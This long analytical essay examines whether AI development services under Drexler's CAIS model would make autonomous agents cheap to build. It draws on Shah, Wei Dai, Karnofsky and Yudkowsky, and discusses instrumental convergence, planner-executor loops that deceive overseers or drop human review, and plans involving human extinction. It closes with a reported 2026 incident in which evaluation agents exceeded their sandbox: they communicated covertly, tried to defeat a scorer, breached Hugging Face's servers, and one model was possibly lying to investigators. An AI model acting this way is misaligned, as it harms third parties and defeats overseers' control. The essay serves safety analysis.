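# Would automated AI development services make autonomous general agents cheap to build?

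## AI services, development services and unified agents

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence could develop and what form it could take. It comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, highly capable AI is a large and growing collection of services. Each performs some task for a client, and some build new AI systems on request. No single machine has to have every ability, and none needs long-term aims of its own.

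In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, worked out what could go wrong if that machine were an agent pursuing goals in the world. Drexler's alternative keeps the intelligence explosion but does not require such an agent. One objection is that a service able to build whatever a client requests could also build the agent.

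### AI as a product of research and development

AI research and development involves picking a problem, designing a system, assembling data, and then training, testing and revising the system. Drexler treats each of these steps as a task like any other. He argues that advances in AI will let machines take over and speed up human tasks of every kind. The parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will automate and speed up that research too, in the limit all of it.

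The argument depends entirely on its opening assumption, that AI can eventually automate any human task. Given that assumption, it doesn't matter how fast automation happens or which tasks are automated first. Drexler could cite early cases from 2017, when researchers used programs to search for better neural network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched, and he expected that to stay true for some time.

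Improvements in this process feed back through the whole field. A better training method improves the tools that produce the next one, without any single system having to rewrite itself. Drexler therefore calls this recursive *technology* improvement, to distinguish it from the self-improvement of a particular machine.

### Services, and the service that makes services

Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The bounds apply to the task, not to how much the system knows or how well it performs, so a superhuman translator with a deep knowledge of history and chemistry would still be a service. Some services are also agents in an everyday sense. A car that drives itself to an address acts in the world, but its task ends when it arrives.

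A collection of such services can take on any task, even though no single service can and there will always be some job that no existing service does. This is possible if the collection includes development services, which build other AI systems. When a client brings a novel job, a development service trains a new system or combines several old ones. Drexler summarized this in his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, by saying that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

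"Intelligence" can mean learning quickly, as when we call a child intelligent, or already being good at something, as when we call an expert intelligent. The two come together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A training process does the learning, and it can produce a fixed piece of software that performs the task without learning anything further. Development services can therefore have the open-ended ability to acquire new abilities while their products stay unchanged after release.

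### From a request to a working translator

Suppose a hospital group asks for a system that translates discharge letters from English into Polish. (The hospital is an invention; the steps follow Drexler's account.)

The development service starts with a vague request. Drawing on language understanding and a predictive model of what people tend to approve of or object to, it asks the client questions, such as whether the translator should flag uncertain drug names or give its best guess, and how long a ward can wait for a letter. After the client answers, the service proposes a few designs at different costs, and the client picks one.

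The development service then builds the system, mostly from existing parts. Google researchers had shown by 2016 that one model with 278 million parameters could handle twelve language pairs and come reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. A development service could therefore take an existing multilingual model, add components with medical vocabulary, and train the combined system on letters paired with existing human translations. It scores the output, adjusts the design and trains again. The training pairs, the scoring rule and the limits on computing cost define the task, and nobody writes a formal definition of translation at any stage.

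Before release, other services try to make the product fail. They look for mistranslated dosages, and rival critics compare its output with that of competing designs. This testing is easier because the product doesn't change while it is being tested. After release, monitoring services collect doctors' corrections from all the hospitals. The development service uses them to produce a new version, tests it, and replaces the old version with it.

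The hospital's finished system takes in text and puts out text. It contains no machinery for building AI systems. The development job is also bounded, since it has a budget and ends when the client has a working product. Apart from the data and the vocabulary, almost nothing in the sequence is specific to translation, so a client could request a very different product, including an agent.

### Generality, autonomy and open-ended goals

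A unified agent is a single AI system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals over long periods without step-by-step direction. Drexler's term "AGI agent" covers only unified agents that also modify themselves. In such an agent, the machinery for developing new capabilities is part of the same opaque system that uses them.

The definition of a unified agent bundles three properties, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

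Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. The CAIS collection as a whole is fully general, but it need not be autonomous or have open-ended goals. Autonomy is how long a system can work before someone has to direct it. A self-driving car is fairly autonomous within a very small range of tasks. A goal is open-ended if no state of affairs counts as finishing it. "Make as much money as possible" is open-ended, unlike "Translate this letter", because there is always more money to make and more time to make it.

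Open-endedness worries people most because of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence: some subgoals help with almost any long-term goal. He lists five of these convergent instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. An agent that pursues these has reason to resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. Even a goal that sounds small can lead an agent to pursue these subgoals. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

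Drexler replies that the list applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future, and most practical tasks have no such goals. Acquiring more computers next year would not help a translation system with the sentence it is translating now, however intelligent the system becomes. He also argues that when developers optimise a system for one task and penalise computing time, they remove computation that does not serve the task, such as planning to seize power.

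This is a good argument, but only for systems whose developers did set a bounded objective and penalise resource use. Shah is broadly sympathetic but has two reservations. First, a bounded service would still pursue an instrumental goal that helps it before the bound is reached, so the length of the task matters. Second, he does not think the argument covers systems that learn or plan while in use, for example by writing to an external memory, because they can develop behaviour that the training process never selected for. Drexler himself accepts that combined services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and says that this needs further study.

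### A planner joined to an executor

How a system's parts fit together also matters. Shah contrasted two kinds of system that could carry out a long project. In the first, which is roughly Drexler's AGI agent, developers train the whole system toward a single long-term goal, so all of its intelligence serves that goal. It has no separate plan for anyone to inspect, and it would resist attempts to change that goal.

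The other kind is a composed agent, which behaves like a unified agent but consists of separate parts running in a loop. In this example, a planner runs for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor carries out the next step. Each does a bounded job, so each could be a service, and together they can attempt anything the planner can plan for. Nobody trained the pair toward a goal of its own, and its goal depends on what someone asks the planner to do.

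Shah at first thought that such a pair would have no convergent instrumental goals. Wei Dai, a critic of Drexler's report, objected that a planner told to cure cancer might, within its hour, write a plan that involves deceiving the people who would stop it. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", out of the service and into the plan. He still thought them easier to deal with there, since a person or a model of human approval can check a plan before anything happens. That seems right, but the advantage depends on whether the person who assembles the parts keeps the checking step.

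### Four cases

In current AI systems, a **base model** is a large model after its first and most expensive stage of training, usually on large amounts of text, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. **Post-training** is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, a specialist or an agent. A **scaffold** is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it.

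Four cases show where the lines fall.

| Case | Generality | Autonomy | Goal | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | One task, broad knowledge | None beyond the text in hand | Ends with the translation | Service |
| Coding assistant | Broad | Works alone within a job | Ends when the job is done | Service with the build of a composed agent |
| Company-running system | Broad | Works alone indefinitely | Profit, with no end point | Composed or unified agent |
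| Self-modifying agent | Broad, and extended by the agent itself | Complete | Open-ended | Unified agent, Drexler's "AGI agent" |

The coding assistant is the hard one to classify. When someone asks it to fix a fault in a program, the model reads the files, proposes a change, uses the scaffold to run the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass, then stops. It is a service by Shah's definition because the job has an end, but it also uses a general model to plan, act and correct itself in a loop.

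Drexler's 2019 examples assumed, as a further safeguard, that a system built for one task would lack the abilities needed for others. He wrote that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. Large language models have overturned this assumption, because the same model can translate a letter, draft a plan and write software. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) acknowledged that the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well. That judgement is defensible if the model is read as a claim about tasks and how people organise them, because CAIS never depended on a particular kind of technology. But the systems that perform bounded tasks now have many abilities beyond those tasks, so safety depends more on the bounds themselves.

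Whether an AI system that runs a company is a set of services or an agent with an open-ended goal depends on who sets the strategy. If AI services analyse markets and propose options while directors choose among them, the company is using services, and Drexler expects senior people to want to keep it that way. If the owners instead connect a system to the internet and tell it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, they have given it an open-ended goal. In Drexler's example, such a system might take a short position, a bet that some price will fall, and then raise its value by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He says that people who deliberately build such systems present particularly difficult problems.

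The self-modifying agent is the easiest of the four to classify and may be the least important. A system with fixed parameters can pursue profit without limit just as well as one that rewrites itself. Drexler's several arguments that self-modification brings no practical benefit therefore don't apply to most unified agents, and they are even less relevant to composed ones.

### What depends on the distinction

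The safety case for CAIS draws on ordinary engineering. Developers can test a component that does not change, limit the information it receives, have independent services criticise its output, and leave large decisions to people. These advantages are real, but they depend on the powerful systems being services. If development services lead straight to unified or composed agents, the advantages are temporary and the case for services is weaker. Drexler acknowledges this risk in his later essay, where he wrote that under the services model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

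How much this damages the model depends largely on two things. The first is the extra money, labour and knowledge someone would still need to obtain a unified or composed agent once development services exist. The second is the interval between the arrival of highly capable development services and the first dangerous agent that someone builds with them. Drexler wants to use that interval for what he calls unopposed preparation, which means using advanced services to build strong defences before any dangerous agent exists. If obtaining an agent takes almost no extra money, labour or knowledge, the interval could be very short.

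## The objection, premise by premise

In January 2019, the month Drexler's report came out, Wei Dai asked why people wouldn't use AI services to design an agent, or assemble one from services, as soon as they could. If they did, he argued, superintelligent agents would arrive at nearly the same time as superintelligent services, leaving no period of unopposed preparation. Drexler had argued that powerful services will come before powerful agents, or readily could. Wei Dai replied that this is only a claim about order, and that a strategy that depends on preparation time also needs a long enough gap. Drexler's claim would be true even if services arrived only a week before agents.

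### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the objection has four premises, an intermediate conclusion and a final step.

1. Scope: services that can build any AI system can build a unified agent.
2. Cost: once those services exist, the added cost of an agent is small.
3. Demand: someone wants a unified agent.
4. Restraint: nothing effective stops them from getting one. So agents follow soon after services.
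5. Interval: if the interval is short, defences will not be ready, and services give little lasting protection.

The argument applies equally to a composed agent and a unified one, because it concerns only what the system does.

The scope premise is only about what is possible. The word "soon" in the intermediate conclusion depends on the premises about cost, demand and restraint, which must all hold for the same client. A government that can afford an agent might not want one, and a lone enthusiast who wants one might have no access to the services. The argument succeeds if a single person or organisation, anywhere, can afford an agent, wants one and meets no effective obstacle. The demand premise is therefore modest. Denying the restraint premise is much harder, because it requires restraint that works on every client who would otherwise order an agent. Demand and restraint also depend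 on cost, since a cheaper agent increases the number of people who could afford one and would have to be stopped.

The final step depends on how long strong defences take to build. A year is ample if services can build them in a month, but not if the work takes ten years. The step also assumes that the first agents would be dangerous in a world already full of equally capable services. Drexler doubts this because what Bostrom called "superpowers" are advantages over everyone else, which an agent surrounded by equally capable systems would not have.

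### What Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts the scope premise. He equates the "C" in CAIS with the "G" in AGI, and he says in section 13.3 of his report that anyone who thinks an agent could provide services beyond the reach of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. He writes that the model "of course extends to" potentially dangerous services, including "the service of building unaligned AGI agents", meaning agents whose goals conflict with human ones.

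In section 12.10 he goes further, arguing that people could presumably also use systems that build superintelligent AI to build classic AGI agents, so the services "would lower barriers to the development of AGI". Because so many people want to achieve AGI, he says it will probably be achieved "unless actively prevented". He adds that AGI may be less threatening if people have already used advanced services to make the world secure.

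Drexler says in Section 14.4 that comprehensive services necessarily include building useful agents with stable, bounded capabilities. But people could also use superintelligent services to build general, autonomous, self-modifying systems that fit the description of a risky agent. He says such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks without proper direction or constraint.

In section 29.4 he says that, "absent imposed constraints", any environment that supports comprehensive services could provide the service of implementing superintelligent agents. He adds that this differs from the classic story because people would already have powerful services to advise and protect them.

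This point appears in the report's abstract, which states that strongly self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value even as their implementation becomes more accessible". Drexler was blunter in his 2023 essay, where he wrote that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease" and that their development seemed likely, even though the rise of services had made them less valuable.

Some of these concessions are stronger than others. Sections 13.3, 14.4 and 29.4 concern only the scope premise, which is about what services could build. Section 12.10 also touches on cost and demand, because it makes claims about lower barriers and a widespread desire for AGI. But barriers could be lower and still be high. If the price of an agent fell by 99 percent, from a hypothetical trillion dollars to ten billion, almost nobody could pay it.

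Drexler accepts that AI services could build an agent, so the dispute is about the other four steps. On cost, he says an AGI agent needs conceptual breakthroughs that CAIS does not. On demand, he calls the incentives to build risky self-modifying agents "remarkably small" and says such agents offer no compelling value. On restraint, the phrase "unless actively prevented" leaves open whether prevention is possible. On the interval, he thinks a well-prepared world could contain even superintelligent agents that do not share its values.

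### When the scope premise might be false

The scope premise could still fail for a while. Drexler describes the services as "asymptotically" comprehensive, meaning that they come ever closer to covering all tasks but may not get there by any particular date. Along the way, he expects fundamental innovations to keep depending on people for some time. If an agent needs a conceptual breakthrough, development services could for a time be superb at building anything people know how to describe, but unable to supply the missing idea.

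During that period the scope premise would be false, but the interval would already have begun, because it starts once development services are highly capable, even if they are incomplete. This is probably the best argument for a long interval that the report supports, and defenders would have something useful to do in that time.

How long the period lasts is a separate question. Finding conceptual breakthroughs is a research task, so the model's opening assumption implies that AI can eventually automate it. Services that could never find the idea behind an agent would not be comprehensive. Wei Dai also asked why this breakthrough should come later than the others that CAIS requires. The definition of CAIS doesn't settle this, because it describes what the services can eventually do, not the order in which they gain those abilities.

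Drexler himself has since weakened the case for a delay. In 2023 he wrote that large language models suggest general agentic systems "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". If so, there may be no missing idea, only ordinary development work, and the cost of building these systems depends on how much of that work remains.

### Everything except agents

A defender of CAIS could try defining "comprehensive" as every service except building agents. This would give up a little generality and make the scope premise false by definition. Drexler doesn't do this, and several of his own arguments make it difficult.

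One premise concerns the technology that would let a system improve itself. Drexler argues that nobody has to build a self-improving agent, because developers could use the same technology to automate AI development instead. He says the mechanisms of improvement have "no special connection to agents". But if so, they have no special connection to services either, and a developer who has them can build whichever the client prefers.

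There is also the problem of the parts. An agent needs to plan, use tools, remember what it has done and notice when something goes wrong. All of these are useful in bounded products, and the report contains a long defence of superintelligent design and planning services. A catalogue that left out everything an agent could use would be missing much of what makes the services valuable. If the catalogue includes the parts, a client can order them separately and never mention an agent. (Whether joining a planner to an executor would be enough is a dispute about cost.)

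Drexler's own plan for making a builder safe is the hardest case for the exception. He imagines developers who are about to create opaque, self-improving systems that they do not trust. They go back to saved copies of earlier systems and repeat the development with different data and objectives. This time, many versions compete to produce what he calls a learning kernel. This is a compact system that can produce further systems to perform a set of benchmark tasks, given those tasks, computing power and some auxiliary components.

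The developers score each kernel on a weighted sum of its description length (the number of bits needed to specify it) and the resources it uses to produce the further systems. A lower score is better, and description length gets most of the weight. Facts about geography or chemistry make a kernel longer and so worsen its score, and it doesn't need them because the later training data can provide whatever a particular task requires. Competition therefore removes nearly all knowledge of the world. Drexler argues that it also removes any plausible basis for dangerous plans, even if the systems doing the optimising are untrustworthy.

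If this works perfectly, the builder will know almost nothing about the world and have no plans to affect it. It will still be a general builder, though, so making it harmless does not limit what a client can order from it. The suggested benchmark tasks include strategic planning and software development, and Drexler says the method could provide a clean basis for development under either the AGI-agent model or CAIS.

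### Ability and permission

The remaining possibility is a service that could build an agent but refuses to. Its refusal would come from a restriction on what it is permitted to build, rather than a limit on what it is able to build. Section 29.4 makes the same distinction with the words "absent imposed constraints". Somebody has to decide on the constraints and enforce them, because they do not follow from the services being comprehensive.

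Drexler says elsewhere in the report that the services model is both descriptive and prescriptive: growing collections of services can reach any level of ability, and developers should keep to services because this is the safer way to get the benefits. These two claims are easy to confuse. AI might be delivered as services and bought by the task for years, and a developer could still ignore the prescription and accept an order for an agent.

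Permission also requires some rule about which orders to refuse. Drexler makes it harder for himself to supply one by saying that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". Suppose the hospital group that ordered a translator next asks for a system that also books the follow-up appointments mentioned in the letters. Then it orders one that watches the waiting lists and moves staff between clinics to shorten them, then one that runs the outpatient department within an annual budget, and finally one that keeps the whole group solvent, indefinitely and without supervision. The group started with a translator that was plainly not an agent and ended with a system that plainly is, but each order was a modest extension of the one before, so it is hard to say which of them the development service should have refused.

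A rule based on a single property would not help much. A ban on generality would exclude coding assistants, and a ban on long unsupervised operation would exclude much monitoring software that nobody worries about. A ban on open-ended goals comes closer to the danger, but a client can evade it by changing "make as much money as possible" to "make as much money as possible by 2040". The new end date is distant enough that acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown would still help achieve the goal.

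Still, people often write workable rules where there is no sharp boundary. Countries set speed limits even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. Drexler suggests something similar when he says that, for any given level of safety, a better understanding of risk will widen the range of systems known to be safe. Developers could stay inside that range and extend it as they learn. They would have to turn down some harmless and profitable orders, which would give those clients a reason to look for a less careful developer. Such developers may well exist, since Drexler expects the capacity for AI research and development to be widely distributed.

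The lack of a clear line also makes it hard to say when the first dangerous agent has appeared and the interval has ended. In the hospital example, the danger grows with each order, so people could disagree for a long time about whether the interval was over. Some of those relying on it to prepare might notice only afterwards that it had ended.

### The same objection to tools and oracles

The objection is older than CAIS. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a debate, first by telephone and then by email, between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype. They argued about whether the Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, was working on the right problem. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a simple alternative to agents, an AI that works out what would happen if someone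 took various actions and then reports its findings.

Karnofsky sketched the program. It converts the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, then goes through the possible actions, predicting the outcome of each from a fixed body of data and scoring it. Finally, it reports the highest-scoring action to the user. He compared the program to Google Maps, which gives directions but leaves the driving to the user.

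Tallinn replied that "a trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal could undo all this. The program would repeatedly ask the AI for the best next action and carry out the answer. In his example, it keeps asking which packets of data to send across the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also used a classification from the book Bostrom was then writing, which distinguished oracles that answer questions, genies that fulfil wishes and sovereigns with an open-ended mandate to act. Tallinn asked whether it wasn't rather trivial to turn Karnofsky's program into a genie or a sovereign by adding a main loop.

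Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". He granted that a loop could be added, but said a program that can only send data might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with money. He had also remarked that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was stating the cost and demand premises eight years before CAIS. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed fairly quickly about what was possible and spent their effort discussing what people would find easy or attractive.

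That answer assumes a "reasonable" person, but one unreasonable person is enough for the objection to hold. Karnofsky had considered such people, and he expected a greedy owner of the program to ask it how to take control of the world and then follow the instructions. He thought the owner would be foolish to let it act unsupervised. This is a serious point about who would want an agent, but it is little reassurance about safety, and Karnofsky did not claim that it was. He agreed that the program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted.

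Karnofsky published his criticism the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The part about tools circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It again begins with Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a representative of the institute said that the argument about tools, like some others, was incorrect but that the institute had not yet answered it in clear writing.

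Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside, since each needs a model of the world and a way of searching for good plans. The idea that someone would add a loop was not his main argument. He also argued that a tool could do harm without acting. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain, and the patient believes it and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

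His remarks about Rubik's Cube bear more directly on the scope premise. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions by unaided thought. People managed it by studying the structure of the puzzle and then writing software that searches in a better way than they can. A planning tool that was supposed to improve on human results in general would have to do the same, which means original research in computer science and writing its own programs. It would then contain something very like a development service, whether or not anyone had asked for one, and the scope premise would apply to it. (This doesn't hold for modest tools. A route planner can get by with a known search method forever.)

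Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without waiting for human approval. Car stability control and high-frequency trading programs act on their own because asking a person would be impractical or add too little. Tallinn had raised a similar worry that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a human.

Drexler's model avoids one weakness of Karnofsky's. The tool in Karnofsky's 2011 sketch is a single program with a general ability to predict and plan, so adding a loop creates an agent with all of that ability. Under CAIS, the abilities can be spread over many services, and a loop around a translator produces only more translation. But CAIS also has a weakness that the tool lacked. Someone who wants to turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent has to modify it and use it in a way its designers did not intend, while a client of a development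 service only has to order one, because the service exists to build AI systems on request.

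## How much extra work an agent takes once the services exist

Development services may be able to build an agent on request, but the work could still be enormous. They might have to solve problems that never came up in building translators or coding assistants. The cost premise is that this extra work is small. Drexler thinks it is large, because an agent is more complex than the services that would build it and depends on ideas that those services don't need.

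### Everything inside one machine

Under CAIS, each new ability is added as a separate component, whereas an AGI agent has to hold every ability in one machine, with one set of goals for everything it does. In section 13 of his report, Drexler says those goals would have to motivate "all (and only) useful tasks", while a translator's objective only has to cover translation. He finds the benefit of compressing so much into one agent "difficult to see". He thinks people underestimate the difficulty because grouping everything under one concept makes it look simple.

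He is right that writers who supposed an AI would "improve itself" often skipped over an entire field of research. It is less clear that an agent's extra complexity makes it a lot of work to build for someone who already has the services.

For instance, the services would need their abilities integrated even if no one built an agent. Drexler says that a fully developed collection would include a service that coordinates the others and gives clients a seamless interface to them, much as people might have expected of a well-behaved AGI agent. In emails that Shah posted with his permission, Drexler added that whatever mechanisms integrate abilities inside an opaque agent would presumably work equally well for a system of open services. He was arguing that services lose nothing by being separate, but it also follows that anyone with comprehensive services already has most of the integration an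 agent would need.

The rest of the complexity is largely optional. A client can leave out self-modification, which an agent doesn't need to pursue profit. An agent meant to serve people well in general needs goals that cover all useful tasks and only those. A client who just wants money can give an agent a much simpler goal. That would be dangerous, but the cost premise doesn't require the agent to be safe, and a safe agent may cost much more.

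### The missing ideas

In section 12.6, Drexler writes that building an AGI agent "is widely regarded as requiring conceptual breakthroughs". In section 12.9 he makes the claim himself, adding that applying the agent safely also requires such breakthroughs and that CAIS requires none. He does not say what the breakthroughs are, although the summary of section 12 connects them with self-improvement.

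Section 13.2 says that self-improvement must, by its nature, be equivalent to fully automated and open-ended AI research. Development services that can do such research therefore already have the ability that the missing breakthrough was supposed to supply. Someone would still have to package that ability inside an agent, but this seems like an engineering task rather than another breakthrough. A careless builder can also skip the work of applying it safely.

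Shah suggested that long-range planning was a better candidate for the extra work. He said the techniques available in 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited stretch of time, and it was quite unclear how to use them to get a system that planned very far ahead. That would be a real gap, and developers would never have to fill it to build a translator. He shared Drexler's intuition that the problem was harder in some fundamental way, but admitted he didn't really know why.

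He also described how developers might get past it without understanding it. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for doing well. If developers applied it on a large scale in a very complex environment, the training might produce an agent that planned far ahead, because doing well there required it. This approach would take a lot of computing power but no new theory of planning. Shah thought the scenario was concrete and somewhat plausible, and complained that the CAIS report did not engage with it enough.

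### Arriving later

When Wei Dai asked which parts of the report explained why agents would be harder to build, Shah looked through the table of contents and suggested sections 1, 8, 12.6, 13, 17 and 38. Wei Dai replied that most of these sections support only the claim that agents won't come *earlier* than services, so once services exist, somebody might still easily connect a few of them into an agent. The only exception he found was a passage in section 13.5 about integrating everything into "a single, autonomous, self-modifying agent", and he asked why that integration should add more than negligible complexity.

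Let *d* be the work needed to create an agent beyond the work of creating the services. Everything in section 13 supports the claim that *d* is greater than zero. That claim implies only that the services would arrive before the agent, not how large *d* is.

A large *d* might not defeat the cost premise either, because the services can do the work. If an agent needs ten years of further research by a human team, and the services do that research a hundred times faster, they finish in about five weeks. These numbers are invented, and the true speed-up would probably be smaller, since physical experiments and large training runs don't go faster just because the researchers think faster. The cost premise fails only if *d* remains large after the services have helped, and an argument that agents are complex for human developers doesn't establish that.

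Shah accepted that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to compel everyone to agree. He still thought they gave Drexler's position some support, in terms unfamiliar to most readers in the field.

### An hour of planning, then one step

The planner and executor from Shah's example show how small *d* could be. Suppose someone types "cure cancer" into a file. The planner receives that line, a list of services it can use, and an empty record of what has happened so far. It works for an hour, writes a plan and stops. The executor reads the plan and carries out the next step, perhaps ordering a survey of failed drug trials. It adds the results to the record and stops. A short program then checks whether the goal has been met. It hasn't, so the program gives the planner the same goal and the longer record, and the planner works for another hour.

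Neither part has to store anything between jobs, yet after a year the program could have run the loop thousands of times in pursuit of the same written goal. The system's persistence comes from the file, the record and the program, which are the parts that take the least work to build.

This bears on Shah's original reason for thinking the pair harmless. He asked where the long-term optimisation would come from if you connected bounded services in some straightforward way.

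In Wei Dai's cancer example, the planner has only an hour to write its plan, but that deadline doesn't limit what it can propose, and the plan can cover decades. The plan might even involve human extinction, because nobody would have cancer if everyone were dead. Besides deception, it would probably need steps for securing money and laboratories. The planner gains nothing from these steps and will have stopped running before the first one begins.

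He allowed one exception. Developers might design the services to be *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they accept correction and don't work around their overseers. But then, he said, their corrigibility matters much more than their being services. This seems correct, and it applies beyond the cancer example. Much of the reassurance in the word "service" comes from imagining a service that someone has already made cooperative.

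Shah found it hard to explain why dangerous subgoals should be easier to deal with in the plan than in the service, but the plan has some fairly concrete advantages besides being readable. If a model of human approval checks the plan, its task is only to predict what people would approve of, which doesn't require searching for ways to manipulate them. The owner can also change the goal by editing one line of text.

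Wei Dai, however, was imagining a builder in a hurry who removes the checking step. Nobody then sees the plan to kill everyone before the executor starts on it. The plans also no longer need to make sense to people, so the builder can train the planner to write whatever the executor carries out most efficiently, perhaps in a notation that no person can follow. If the builder then scores the planner on the results of the whole loop, training will favour plans that succeed over plans that look acceptable to a reviewer, including some that succeed because nobody anticipated them. By this stage the builder is training the planner and executor together toward a single long-term goal, and the composed agent is becoming the more dangerous kind of system that Shah had contrasted it with.

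Shah expected that if checking were easy enough it would become standard practice, since builders would gain little by removing it. How much they would gain depends on whether a person or a model does the checking. If a person takes a day to review each hour's plan, removing the review makes the planning loop about 25 times faster, but if a model reviews the plan in ten seconds, removing it saves almost nothing. Competitive builders might well keep automated checks and drop human ones. Either kind of check adds some expense, so a builder who leaves it out gets a composed agent for slightly less than a careful builder pays.

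Shah suspected that Drexler would not call the planner and executor an AGI agent. That is probably true, but it doesn't support the complexity argument. If the pair is not an AGI agent, section 13 gives no reason to think it hard to build, and the label doesn't matter to a client who wants the work done.

The planner could still be difficult to build. Wei Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be one of the last services to arrive, though he noted that Drexler doesn't argue this. If it arrives last, the world could have excellent services for many years without anyone being able to assemble a capable agent. Once it arrives, building an agent takes little more than adding the loop.

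### When one model fills most of the roles

One large language model can serve as the planner, the executor and the checker. This removes much of the work of making the three compatible, which seemed necessary in 2019, when it was natural to imagine them as separate products. The parts communicate in ordinary text, so nobody has to invent a format for passing plans between them.

Drexler acknowledged in his 2023 essay that this made it simpler to put broad abilities into a single system, "significantly (but not decisively) undercutting" his argument. He also observed that a model with no goals of its own can easily play the role of a system that has them, and may propose plans for world conquest if prompted to. In the older argument, giving an agent its goals was one of the hard parts of the design. With a language model, the goal can be a sentence in the prompt, although the model may not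 follow it as intended.

He didn't explain why the argument still has some force, but there are two plausible reasons. Practical applications in 2023 still combined several models and tools, which suggests that a single model was not the best way to do everything. And a model with broad abilities may still lose track of a project that lasts months, so reliability could remain hard to achieve, though how hard would have to be measured. Neither point restores much of the original argument against a composed agent, because language models weakened the part of the complexity argument that applied most directly to such agents, which was the difficulty of joining different abilities.

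Using one model everywhere also makes the checks worse. Drexler relied on independent systems that compete and criticise one another's work, and he called diversity among them essential. If a single model writes the plan and then reviews it, it may miss the same problems both times. A careful builder can use a different model for the review, or train and prompt the copies differently, but using the same model twice is cheapest.

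### A bounded task and an attack on another company

A defender of CAIS could grant that agents are easy to assemble and still argue that systems given bounded tasks will stay within them. On Drexler's account of optimisation, the components of a development system "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about whether bounded tasks have this effect, though it involved language-model agents, not the kind of development services he had in mind.

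OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent received one target program and one known vulnerability, and had to use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The task had a clear end and a limited budget, so it fits Shah's definition of a service. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

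Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets, breaking into its systems and taking private data. They ran code on 41 production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

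The agents did look for answers to steal, but they already had a way to produce the correct flag for any task, which they had worked out within hours of starting to communicate. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understood from OpenAI that this check had never existed, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents spent days looking for ways to get past the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

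The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven expressed interest in learning about or accessing the scorer, 89 wanted task solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives. These figures are approximate because AI agents classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. The investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis and, according to Platformer, could not rule out that it had lied to them. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the same model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity in the attack, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct.

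Even allowing generously for error, the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials are evidence against the idea that bounded tasks keep systems bounded. Acquiring resources is one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, and here it appeared during a task with a definite end. Shah's reservation about bounded services explains how this can happen, since more access might help an agent before its budget runs out. The impossible tasks made this worse, because an agent that can never finish always has something else to try, and only its budget limits it. Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that they had plenty of budget left.

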